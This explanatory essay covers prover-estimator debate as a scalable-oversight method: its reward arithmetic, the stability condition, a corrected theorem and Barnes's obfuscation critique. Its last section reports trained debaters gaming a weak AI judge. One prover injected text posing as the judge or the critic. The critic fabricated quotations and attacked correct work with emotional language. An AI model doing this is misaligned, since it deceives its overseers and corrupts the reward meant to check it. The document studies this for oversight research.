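| Split into modules | Program correct: 0% | The draw always contains a faulty module | 1/16 | 0 |
| Split into functions | Module sound: 75% | All four functions are sound in 75% of draws | 1/4 | 0 |
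| Judge's decision | Function sound: 93.75% | The function is sound 15 times out of 16 | 1 | 0 |

If Alice had admitted the fault, she would have earned $1/64$ against the same Bob. That reward is her only reason to tell the truth here, but it is enough because she earns nothing by lying.

### Why Bob can't doubt everything

Bob could try to hold down an honest Alice's reward by rating everything as doubtful. The growing stakes are there to prevent this.

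Suppose that Alice correctly says that a program is sound. It has two modules with two functions each, and all of them have to work, so $\rho$ is 2 and the stakes are $1/8$, $1/4$, $1/2$ and 1. Bob says that there is only a 40% chance that the program is sound. Alice now gets the opening reward 40% of the time instead of always, which saves Bob $0.6 \times 1/8 = 0.075$ on average. She says that 40% is too low and splits the program into its modules. Bob can now do one of the following:

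- He admits that both modules are sound. The draw contradicts his 40%, and Alice gets $1/4 \times 0.6 = 0.15$.
- He sticks to his story until the next round. To keep a 60% chance that something is wrong, he has to give at least one module a 30% chance of being faulty. Alice picks that module. If he then admits that its functions are sound, she gets $1/2 \times 0.3 = 0.15$.
- He sticks to his story until the end. At least one function in that module then needs a 15% chance of being faulty. Alice takes it to the judge, who finds that it is sound, and she gets $1 \times 0.15 = 0.15$.

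Whenever Bob gives in, he loses 0.15 after gaining 0.075 at the start. In each round he can shrink his error by spreading it over the subclaims, but by a factor of at most $\rho$, and the stakes grow by the same factor. His loss is therefore at least $\rho$ times his initial gain, so his best strategy against an honest Alice is to tell the truth.

This depends on the argument being no more fragile than $\rho$ allows. If the program had 100 modules and the rules still set $\rho$ to 2, Bob could explain his 60% doubt by giving each module a 0.6% chance of being faulty, and Alice would earn almost nothing for correcting any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee the honest prover's reward only for sufficiently stable arguments.

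### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

In the example with one faulty module, Bob's best probabilities were obvious. Real arguments are messier, because some subclaims may be easy for Alice to judge and others impossible, and she may have hunches that are right slightly more often than not. The soundness proof has to show that Bob can always find probabilities that leave her almost nothing to gain.

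It relies on a concept from the theory of prediction. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) considers a forecaster and a set of tests. A test looks at a case, the forecast for that case, and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw from the forecast. A forecaster $\tilde p$ passes if, for every test $A$ in the set,

$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o^*; \tilde p) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o; \tilde p) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

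where $i$ is the case, $o^*$ is the real outcome and $\tilde o$ is the drawn one. Suppose that it rains on 60% of winter days and never in summer, and that a forecaster says 30% every day. A test that only counts rainy days can't fault these forecasts. A test that looks for rain in July can, because the draws contain rain in July and the real weather doesn't. If none of the tests can tell what month it is, 30% every day is good enough.

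Bob forecasts whether subclaims are true, and the tests look for errors in his forecasts that Alice could exploit. Each test is a small program that calls Alice's own strategy to see which subclaim she would pick and whether she would say Bob's probability is "too low" or "too high". Bob's probabilities don't have to be close to the truth, as long as none of these tests can distinguish them from the truth.

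Suppose no test can tell Bob's draws from the true answers by more than a small amount $\delta$, averaged over the questions that come up in training. Then Alice's average reward in any round is less than $2\delta$. Her reward depends on a draw from Bob's new probabilities. Replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes her average reward by less than $\delta$, because otherwise her strategy would be a test that Bob fails. The true answers to the subclaims give the true answer to the current claim, so the reward is now for saying in which direction Bob's previous estimate was wrong. If she could get more than $\delta$ this way, she would have a test that his previous probabilities fail. Even an obfuscated argument therefore gets her almost no reward in any round, apart from the opening reward.

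Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such probabilities exist by describing a procedure for constructing them:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all combinations of true and false subclaims.
2. Look for a test that can tell Bob's draws from the true answers by at least $\delta$.
3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities in the direction that closes the gap, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
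4. Repeat until no such test is left.

For example, suppose Alice always picks the first subclaim and says "too low", and the first subclaim is true in 75% of debates. Bob's initial estimate is 50%, so Alice gains on average. The procedure then raises the probability of every combination in which the first subclaim is true. If Alice has a better strategy, such as picking the first subclaim only on certain kinds of question, that strategy becomes another test, and the procedure corrects Bob's estimates again.

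This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of small corrections when each new error may be chosen by an adversary. Its known guarantee limits how large the gaps can be on average over $T$ corrections. Here the limit is $3\sqrt{2^q}/\sqrt{T}$. Every correction closed a gap of at least $\delta$, so there can be at most

$$T \le \frac{9 \cdot 2^q}{\delta^2}$$

of them. With four subclaims and a $\delta$ of 0.01, that is 1.44 million.

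The number of corrections doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. If Alice can't factor a number, none of her tests depends on which interval contains the factor, so Bob never needs a correction for it. He only has to match her ability to exploit his estimates, which is limited by her computing power. Each correction uses one of her tests, so his final program is essentially a long list of calls to Alice's strategy, with a little arithmetic after each.

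But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the procedure "cannot be run". Checking whether a test can tell Bob's draws from the true answers requires knowing the true answers, and for a hard argument that would take an exponential amount of computation. In the factoring debate, it would mean having the factors. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists among programs of a certain size, but not how to build him. Training would have to find him using only the rewards from debates.

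In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch for debate, asked Barnes whether she remained unconvinced because a proof that small programs for Bob exist might be too weak to matter in practice. She replied that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a problem for completeness, because a judge can already guard against them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

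### When Alice knows where the flaw is

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Suppose she knows the third module is faulty. She picks it, says that 75% is too high, and gains 0.75 when the judge checks it. The claim she has to defend is false, so she is profiting from a flaw in her own argument.

In the theorem, Bob is protected because he can call Alice's strategy before he commits to his probabilities and see that she would pick the third module. If her choices reliably reveal faulty modules, the corrections will lower his probability for whichever module she is about to pick, so she can't use what she knows without revealing it to him.

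In his reply, Irving said that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same rules of thumb. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the context she works from, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. But if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways that Bob can't defend against. Prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't let a weak model supervise a strong one directly. The estimator has to be about as capable as the prover, and the weak party is the human judge.

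### The size of the estimator

Let $\eta$ be the most that Alice can make on average over the whole debate by exploiting Bob's estimates. The proof then requires a Bob with a program of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q \cdot 2^{3q} \cdot n \cdot d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. The program may call Alice's strategy at every step. The $d^2$ is there because Alice can make a small profit in each round, so a debate with twice as many rounds needs estimates that are twice as precise.

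The factor $2^{3q}$ comes from covering every combination of true and false subclaims. Four subclaims have 16 combinations and give a factor of 4,096. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about $10^{18}$ for 20. The number of subclaims per round therefore has to stay small however long the question is, so a prover with a broad argument has to use more rounds. Bob may need far less in particular cases. In a debate about a prime factor in 1,000 intervals, he can describe all $2^{1000}$ combinations by saying that exactly one interval contains the factor and that all are equally likely. The bound also has to cover arguments with no such pattern.

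The number of rounds matters more than it appears to from the formula, because $\eta$ has to be well below the honest reward, or Alice could still gain by lying. If a debate has ten rounds with four subclaims each, and $\rho$ is 2, an honest Alice earns $1/2^{11}$, or $1/2{,}048$. If $\eta$ is 5% of that, the expression comes to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ times the length of the question, even without the constant factor that the $O$ leaves out. The whole argument tree has only about a million leaves, so reading all of it would take far less work.

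The bound thus describes growth and is not a practical estimate. For a fixed width and a question of fixed length, it grows roughly as $\rho^{2d}$, while the tree grows as $q^d$. By this measure, if $\rho^2$ is smaller than $q$, Bob eventually needs less work than reading the tree, but the tree may have to be very deep. A better proof might tighten the bound considerably, and a trained estimator might need much less work than the bound allows.

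The number of debates needed for training looks more favourable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal appears after roughly $\rho^d$ debates, instead of the $q^d$ that recursive debate needs when Bob has to guess. In the ten-round example, that is about 1,000 debates instead of a million. For an argument like the four modules, where every part has to hold, $\rho$ equals $q$, so the number of debates is no lower.

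### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has one part for each debater. A decomposition is $\mathcal{A}$-provable if a single strategy in $\mathcal{A}$, the set of strategies available to Alice, can answer every subquestion in it.

- Completeness: suppose there is a way of splitting up the questions that is $\mathcal{A}$-provable on all but a fraction $\gamma$ of them, and stable on all but a fraction $\gamma$. Then Alice has an honest strategy that earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, on all but a fraction $2\gamma$ of the questions, however powerful Bob is.
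- Soundness: for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob of the size given above who keeps her average reward, over all questions, below

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

Soundness doesn't require a stable or $\mathcal{A}$-provable argument. A dishonest Alice can choose any split, including one with subclaims that nobody can answer, and the limit still applies. If she is wrong on 30% of questions, her reward is about 30% lower than an honest prover's.

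Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a statement about training by using a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) plays the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given that reply. Here Alice can lead because her honest strategy earns its reward against any Bob. Bob has to follow because the proof constructs his program out of calls to hers, so her strategy must be fixed first.

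The order matters in practice. Suppose Bob has adjusted to an Alice who never looks for small factors, so he gives every interval the same chance of containing a factor. If she starts testing small primes, she will sometimes find a factor in the lowest interval and can object that Bob's probability of there being none is too high. She can exploit his estimates until he adjusts again.

Suppose that the honest decomposition is $\mathcal{A}$-provable on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions and stable on all but a fraction $\epsilon$. It helps to measure every payoff as a share of the honest reward, $1/\rho^{d+1}$. An honest Alice gets at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ on average. An Alice who is wrong on a fraction $\gamma$ of questions gets at most $1 - \gamma + 2\epsilon$, where one $\epsilon$ allows for the flaws in Bob's best estimates and the other for his not quite playing his best reply.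 At an approximate equilibrium, she can't gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching to the honest strategy. Putting these together,

$$(1 - 2\epsilon) - (1 - \gamma + 2\epsilon) < \epsilon, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma < 5\epsilon.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly at every such equilibrium.

Training would have to get very close to the equilibrium for this to apply. In a ten-round debate with $\rho$ equal to 2, an $\epsilon$ of 1% corresponds to a payoff difference of about 0.000005, while the judge's decision in a single debate can change a payoff by almost 1.

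In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Brown-Cohen and three co-authors call this kind of equilibrium a much weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, which would be Bob's best choice whatever Alice did. Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. They expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy.

### An average over questions

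The soundness guarantee holds on average over the training questions, not for each one. If Alice picks one of the four modules at random and says "too low", she gets a positive payoff in three debates out of four, although her claim is false in all of them. So the judge can't infer who was right from the payoff of a single debate.

Unlike in doubly-efficient debate, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict doesn't necessarily help. If Alice always picks the second module of this program, and that module is sound, she will gain the same reward every time. She loses reward on other programs, where the second module is faulty.

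Average payoff can be enough for training, because it determines which habits the reward reinforces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could also use it to check whether training has worked. If Alice's average payoff is close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$, she is answering almost every question correctly. If she can't find arguments that are both stable and within her abilities, her payoff will be lower. The check requires a well-trained Bob, because Alice could also reach a payoff that high by exploiting a weak estimator's mistakes.

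An average-case guarantee is less useful to someone who wants to know whether one particular contract is safe to sign. Alice may be right about 95% of contracts but wrong about this one, and her debate with Bob wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought that an average-case guarantee was probably unavoidable. A few months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gave a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each individual question.

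### Advice for training

Brown-Cohen and Irving think following the protocol exactly may be too restrictive for a practical training method. They and their colleagues recommend keeping its main features.

One idea is that the two debaters should have different jobs. In much of the experimental work on debate, the debaters have the same role and differ only in who speaks first. Here one model would propose a solution and defend it with evidence, and the other would look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. This suits open-ended tasks such as writing a program, where there is nothing to debate until someone proposes a solution.

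Debaters should also state their uncertainty in numbers. A developer could ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word. After Alice has written an argument, she and Bob could each judge whether every step seems true, and the developer could compare their probabilities to see where they disagree. Bob wouldn't have to explain what is wrong with a step he doubts, but he would have to be consistent, and a human would check the last claim.

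Finally, Bob should get several training updates for each of Alice's. Otherwise, the training will reward her for exploiting estimates that he would soon have corrected. If she finds a new way to obfuscate, for example, Bob needs time to learn that such arguments deserve low probabilities before she is rewarded for using it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, followed this advice with small language models, updating the estimator every step and the prover every fifth step, but neither model reliably learned its role.

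## The stability condition and the arguments it rules out

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can doubt a claim without saying what is wrong with it, and Alice earns her reward by correcting his probabilities. She can't correct them if his tiny errors about her subclaims add up to a large error about her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors about the subclaims cause only a small error about the conclusion, and $\rho$ measures how much the errors can grow.

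Suppose that Alice splits a claim into $q$ subclaims whose correct answers are $z^*_1, \dots, z^*_q$, and that a rule $M$ turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. Bob gives a probability to each of the $2^q$ possible combinations $z$. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every error size $\varepsilon$ and every distribution Bob might give,

$$\Pr[z_i \neq z^*_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr[M(z) \neq M(z^*)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

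The distribution can be any at all, so Bob may suppose that several subclaims go wrong together if that does the most damage.

### Chains and majorities

Suppose an argument's conclusion requires all $q$ of its steps to hold, and they do. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong with probability $q\varepsilon$, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then has probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, as the definition allows, but the conclusion fails with probability $q\varepsilon$. This probability can't be higher, because the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. So $\rho = q$.

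Now suppose that $q$ studies have tested a drug, that two thirds of them found a benefit, and that Alice claims most of them did. Each subclaim has the form "study 7 found a benefit". To overturn her claim, Bob needs $q/6$ of the favourable studies to be wrong, which brings their share down to one half. He can sort the $2q/3$ favourable studies into four groups of $q/6$ and claim that each group is wrong as a whole with probability $\varepsilon$ and that no two groups are wrong at once. The conclusion then fails with probability $4\varepsilon$. Again he can't do better, because on average at most $\varepsilon \times 2q/3$ favourable studies are wrong, and the conclusion fails only if at least $q/6$ of them are. So $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are.

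An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ rounds. The table gives this reward for a five-round debate with 12 subclaims per round, assuming every split in the tree is the same kind.

| Argument with 12 subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | $\rho$ | Honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 must hold | 1 | 12 | 1/2,985,984 |
| Majority, 7 in favour | 1 | 7 | 1/117,649 |
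| Majority, 8 in favour | 2 | 4 | 1/4,096 |
| Majority, all 12 in favour | 6 | 2 | 1/64 |

Complexity theorists call the smallest $\rho$ that works the rule's fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers. It is roughly the number of non-overlapping sets of subclaims that could each overturn the conclusion if they were wrong.

The tree in this example has $12^5 = 248{,}832$ leaves. Training needs roughly $\rho^d$ debates for a useful signal, which is 1,024 for the majority with eight in favour and 248,832 for the chain. Recursive debate with an opponent who guesses needs the same number as the chain.

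Splitting a chain into smaller pieces doesn't help. If a proof is split into $q$ pieces at each of $d$ levels, giving $N = q^d$ steps that must all hold, the honest reward is $1/(qN)$. For a calculation with about a million steps, halved 20 times, the honest reward is therefore 1/2,097,152, even if both debaters could redo every step.

More evidence for each claim can lower $\rho$, but it also adds subclaims, and the bound on Bob's program contains the factor $2^{3q}$. With 12 subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion for both the chain and the majority. Going from 12 studies to 18 multiplies the factor by 262,144 and leaves $\rho$ at 4 if two thirds of the studies are still in favour. The chain also needs more precise estimates from Bob because its honest reward is 729 times smaller than the majority's, which multiplies its bound by another $729^2$, or about 530,000.

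### True arguments that earn almost nothing

Suppose the developers set $\rho$ to 4, and an honest Alice brings a true argument that is a chain. Each of five rounds splits a step into 12, which makes 248,832 steps in all. Bob says that exactly one of them is wrong but that he doesn't know which. His probabilities are consistent with each other in every round, so Alice gains nothing from saying "too low" until the judge's decision. The judge then confirms a step that Bob had given a probability of 99.9996%, and Alice gains 1/248,832, about a sixtieth of the 1/4,096 she would have gained with a stable argument.

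Bob could give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument, where one step really is wrong, and they would be right in that case. Alice earns almost nothing in both cases, so completeness requires stability.

Soundness doesn't require stability, because Bob can limit how well a dishonest Alice does however fragile her argument is. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. When stability fails, a developer gets no answer to some questions that Alice could have answered correctly.

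The stability condition rules out arguments about some of the questions that debate was meant for. If one misplaced comma can ruin a contract, the argument that the contract is sound is a chain in which every step must hold. The same is true for a program that any single bug would break. Overlapping tests can give stable support to the claim that a program usually works, but not to the claim that it has no bugs.

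The loss is smaller for questions that rest on uncertain human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared stability to a routine check in medicine, where researchers who combine many studies drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, readers should distrust the conclusion anyway. But an argument can also be fragile only because an expert had to break it into many small steps for a layperson. Each step may be close to certain, and the expert may have good reason to be confident in the whole argument.

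### The error in the first version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability differently. Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time, and a random draw settled each subclaim before he went on to the next, so each probability was conditional on the earlier draws. An argument was stable if errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in these conditional probabilities changed the conclusion's probability by less than $\rho\varepsilon$, with $\rho$ below 1. The main theorem used $\rho = 1/2$, so errors had to shrink by at least half at each level.

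That theorem was wrong. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated 23 July 2026, 13 months after the original.

Conditional probabilities can cause trouble in the program with one faulty module out of four. Bob believes that each module is equally likely to be the faulty one. Suppose the draw makes module 1 faulty. To be consistent with his beliefs, Bob must then say that module 2 is certainly sound. But the draw was only a random number, and module 2 still has a 25% chance of being faulty. Alice, who is falsely defending the program, can pick module 2, say that 100% is too high, and gain 0.25 on average when the judge checks it. If she always waits for the last module, when Bob must give a probability of either 0% or 100%, she gains 0.375 on average. Under the corrected rules, the debate continues with the module's overall 75% probability of being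 sound, whatever the draw was, and she gains nothing on average.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimates | One subclaim at a time, given the earlier draws | One distribution over all combinations |
| Allowed values of $\rho$ | Below 1 | Up to $q$ |
| A chain of $q$ steps | Excluded | Allowed, with $\rho = q$ |
| Honest reward | About $1/n$ for a question of $n$ bits | $1/\rho^{d+1}$ |
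| Growth of Bob's program with $q$ | $q \cdot 2^{2q}$ | $q \cdot 2^{3q}$ |
| General method for making arguments stable | Majority votes over independent evidence | None |

The two definitions can give very different values for the same argument. Suppose each of the eight favourable studies among the 12 has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails if at least two of them are wrong. Under the 2025 definition, each study's chance stays at 1% whatever happened to the others, so the conclusion fails only about 0.27% of the time, less often than any single study. Under the 2026 definition, Bob may suppose that the studies fail in pairs, and then the conclusion fails 4% of the time. The corrected theorem accepts many more arguments, but its guarantee for them is much weaker.

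The 2025 acknowledgements thank the proof assistant Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. An error still got into print, even though the people who wrote the proof had good reason to check it.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 preprint also contained a method for making fragile arguments stable, modelled on John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Wherever an argument relied on one human judgement, Alice would supply many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, and she would repeat this at every level of the tree. The amount of evidence multiplies with each level, so with five pieces per vote and five levels, each original judgement needs 3,125 pieces.

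Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. This matters for safety because, if pieces of evidence share a flaw, most of them can support a false conclusion. A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out how much damage this could do.

Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 11 pieces is wrong about once in two billion cases. But suppose all 11 rely on one hidden assumption that is false 1% of the time, and are wrong exactly when it is false. Each piece is still wrong 1% of the time, so checking the pieces individually reveals nothing unusual. The majority is now also wrong 1% of the time, and adding a thousand more pieces that rely on the same assumption would not lower that rate.

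Weaker correlations also limit how much extra evidence can help. If the correlation between the errors of any two pieces is 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent votes. The post uses a standard inequality to bound the risk that the majority is wrong when a judge knows only the error rate and this correlation. With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.01, the majority can fail up to about 0.04% of the time, however many pieces there are. The post presents a blind spot that spoils every piece at once as the worst case, but that makes the vote fail only about 0.01% of the time. A blind spot that spoils just over half the pieces does more harm, because it can occur about four times as often without raising the correlation. In both cases, the risk stops falling as Alice adds evidence.

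A partial defence is to estimate the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and refuse to rely on votes where the ceiling is too high. A patient adversary could get round this by building up a clean record first. Letting the debaters argue about independence would raise the same question about the evidence in that debate.

The post formalises a problem that the 2025 preprint had already named. It doesn't claim that the preprint's theorem about majority votes is false, since the theorem assumes independence. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols, and nobody who does had checked the argument.

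The corrected paper drops the criticised construction. Its new definition doesn't assume independence either, since Bob may suppose that any group of subclaims goes wrong together. But the difficulty returns whenever Alice argues from a majority. Suppose all 12 drug studies used the same faulty blood test. Eight of them, a majority, did find a benefit, but the drug may still be useless. To conclude that the drug works, Alice needs a further subclaim that the studies don't share a serious flaw. The conclusion fails if that subclaim is wrong, so $\rho$ rises from 4 to 5 and the honest reward after five rounds falls from 1/4,096 to 1/15,625. Someone also has to be able to tell whether the subclaim is true.

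### Sending proofs to a proof checker

Mathematical proofs are the clearest examples of long chains, and extra evidence is hard to find for a single step of algebra. The corrected paper proposes sending mathematical subclaims to Lean, so that a proof Lean accepts can be a single leaf of the argument tree, however many steps it has. If the case for a drug includes a calculation with a million steps, debating it by repeated halving would add 20 rounds and cut Alice's honest reward by a factor of at least a million. With Lean, the debaters would use their rounds for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the studies measured the right thing.

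Alice has to write out the whole formal proof, as in doubly-efficient debate, but only for the mathematical parts. Someone also has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim she made in words, which adds only one more step that has to be correct. The proposal doesn't help with contracts, because Lean can't check them.

### How much the result should change people's minds

Barnes commented on the 2025 version under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and believed the next version would change it, but the corrected version has the same title.

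Her main reason was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples Barnes and Christiano published in 2020. Solving them requires distinguishing a certain kind of true argument from an obfuscated one, and prover-estimator debate does better than rejecting both only when the true argument is stable. She also read the 2025 definition as ruling out every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The 2026 definition admits these arguments, but the rewards are so small that her objection still holds in practice.

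Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. One is that it might rarely come up, either because her recipe for writing obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together, or because honest debaters usually have a short, stable argument available. She suspected that participants in the OpenAI experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one of Christiano's, a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation. Such a model may be right about a word because of faint patterns across millions of sentences, which no short argument would convey.

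The other hope is a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know where a flaw was. The proof behind a primality test is a chain, but a debater who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma is correct. Nobody can do that for the claim that some interval contains no prime factor. If a judge could tell these cases apart, it could trust long and fragile arguments like the primality proof. The stability condition can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims.

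Irving agreed with her and added that the argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise she could re-encode any question in algebra, as the single-prover protocols do, and get as much independent evidence as she liked about quantities that neither debater could compute. In the post, he and Brown-Cohen had written that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

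Pfau pressed Barnes on why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He argued that if obfuscation only ever threatened completeness, this was news to most people who knew about the problem, and they should change their views significantly. The two positions are compatible, because the result gives people who feared that debate would reward false arguments a reason to worry less, at least in theory, but offers little to those who wanted debate to reward the true arguments in the 2020 examples.

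For future work, Barnes was more excited about making protocols work in practice than about further pure theory. Pfau shared her interest in whether honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument, called this a priority, and suggested a way to test it. The debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps doesn't settle which proof the book uses. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau picked this kind of question because it resembles advice about research, and he said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

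## What trained language-model debaters learn to do

The people who wrote Barnes and Christiano's argument trees were trying to deceive a judge, but a language model could learn to write obfuscated arguments without anyone intending it. During training, its opponent will find the errors in some of its false arguments and miss them in others. The arguments whose errors it misses earn more reward, so training strengthens whatever habits produced them.

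No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether language-model debaters learn to make obfuscated arguments. Experiments up to October 2026 mostly found that debaters learn to exploit the judge, which is a simpler problem.

### What a test would need

A real test of obfuscation has to meet four conditions:

1. The debaters train to win. A model that only follows a prompt has had no chance to discover which false arguments survive an attack.
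2. The experimenters know the right answer, and both debaters can reach it. Otherwise a critic that finds no flaw may simply believe the false conclusion.
3. The false argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with the computation it has.
4. The experimenters record whether the critic finds the flaw, as well as who wins.

For example, experimenters could give both debaters the answer to a mathematics problem but not its derivation. One debater would write a 40-step argument for a different answer, and the other would have to name a false step. If exactly one step is false, a critic that guesses finds it 2.5% of the time. Some steps must be claims the critic can't settle, because otherwise it could check all 40. If the critic's success rate fell towards 2.5% during training, the other debater would be learning to obfuscate. The experimenters could then give the critic ten times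 as much computation to see whether the flaw was infeasible to find or only a little harder to find.

The fourth condition is there because a false argument can also win through judge hacking, in which a trained debater exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of making a better case. For instance, a judge may prefer longer answers or believe whoever sounds more certain. If the judge never made a mistake about a small claim, judge hacking would stop working, but an obfuscated argument would still win because the critic never directs the judge to the false claim.

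### Learning to work on the judge

The first training experiments used questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Anthropic (2023) trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for either of two answers and trained the judge alongside it, which raised the judge's accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a gain of four percentage points with a small Llama model, and no such trend when they trained a consultant with no opponent. Both debaters could read the whole passage, so neither experiment contained a flaw that a debater couldn't find. Anthropic's wider plan mentioned obfuscated arguments and would let a debate end undecided if neither side made a clear case, but the judge in these runs had to pick an answer.

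Most of the 2026 experiments use a different format, in which Alice writes a solution to a problem, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. Nobody tells Alice which answer to defend.

In July 2026 a small team published training runs of this kind on competition mathematics. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, played Alice and Bob, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In one version Bob criticised the solution once, and in the other Alice replied and Bob had the last word. For comparison, the team also trained Alice with only the judge, and with the known answers in place of a judge.

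Alice's solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate gave better results than the judge alone but worse than the known answers. Bob learned to condemn everything, telling the judge in harsh, emotional language that correct solutions were incomplete. In the longer version, he first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge in this version was rejecting far more correct solutions than before.

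Alice could improve under such a judge because her training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Alice loses nearly every debate, but correct solutions still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training pushes her towards them.

Bob had learned to exploit a judge who distrusts any argument that someone attacks. The judge believed in flaws that didn't exist, so the runs gave no evidence of a real flaw that couldn't be located. The runs are also weak evidence for any more general claim, because the published comparison used a single random seed and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

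Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers argue that the July team's problems were too easy for its models, so the debaters had little to learn. They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for the debaters and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

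When Alice trained with the judge alone, she soon found ways to fool it that didn't require subtle mathematical errors. She inserted passages into her solutions that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated her steps. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

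With Bob in the game, Alice's late solutions didn't show these tricks, though she still took shortcuts. Her accuracy on new problems also peaked higher.

| What Alice trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The two-point gain is small, but Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. That may matter more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

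Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from Alice made the weakened judge more reliable, although she also used capital letters and accusations.

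Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from exposing a flaw he has found. The honest debaters at OpenAI had similar difficulty explaining an ambiguous word in 250 characters.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they tolerate Bob's behaviour. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks improve her solutions. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client whether or not the client is guilty. But if Bob attacks sound and flawed solutions with equal conviction, the judge can learn only from the specific error he names, and in an obfuscated argument he can't name one.

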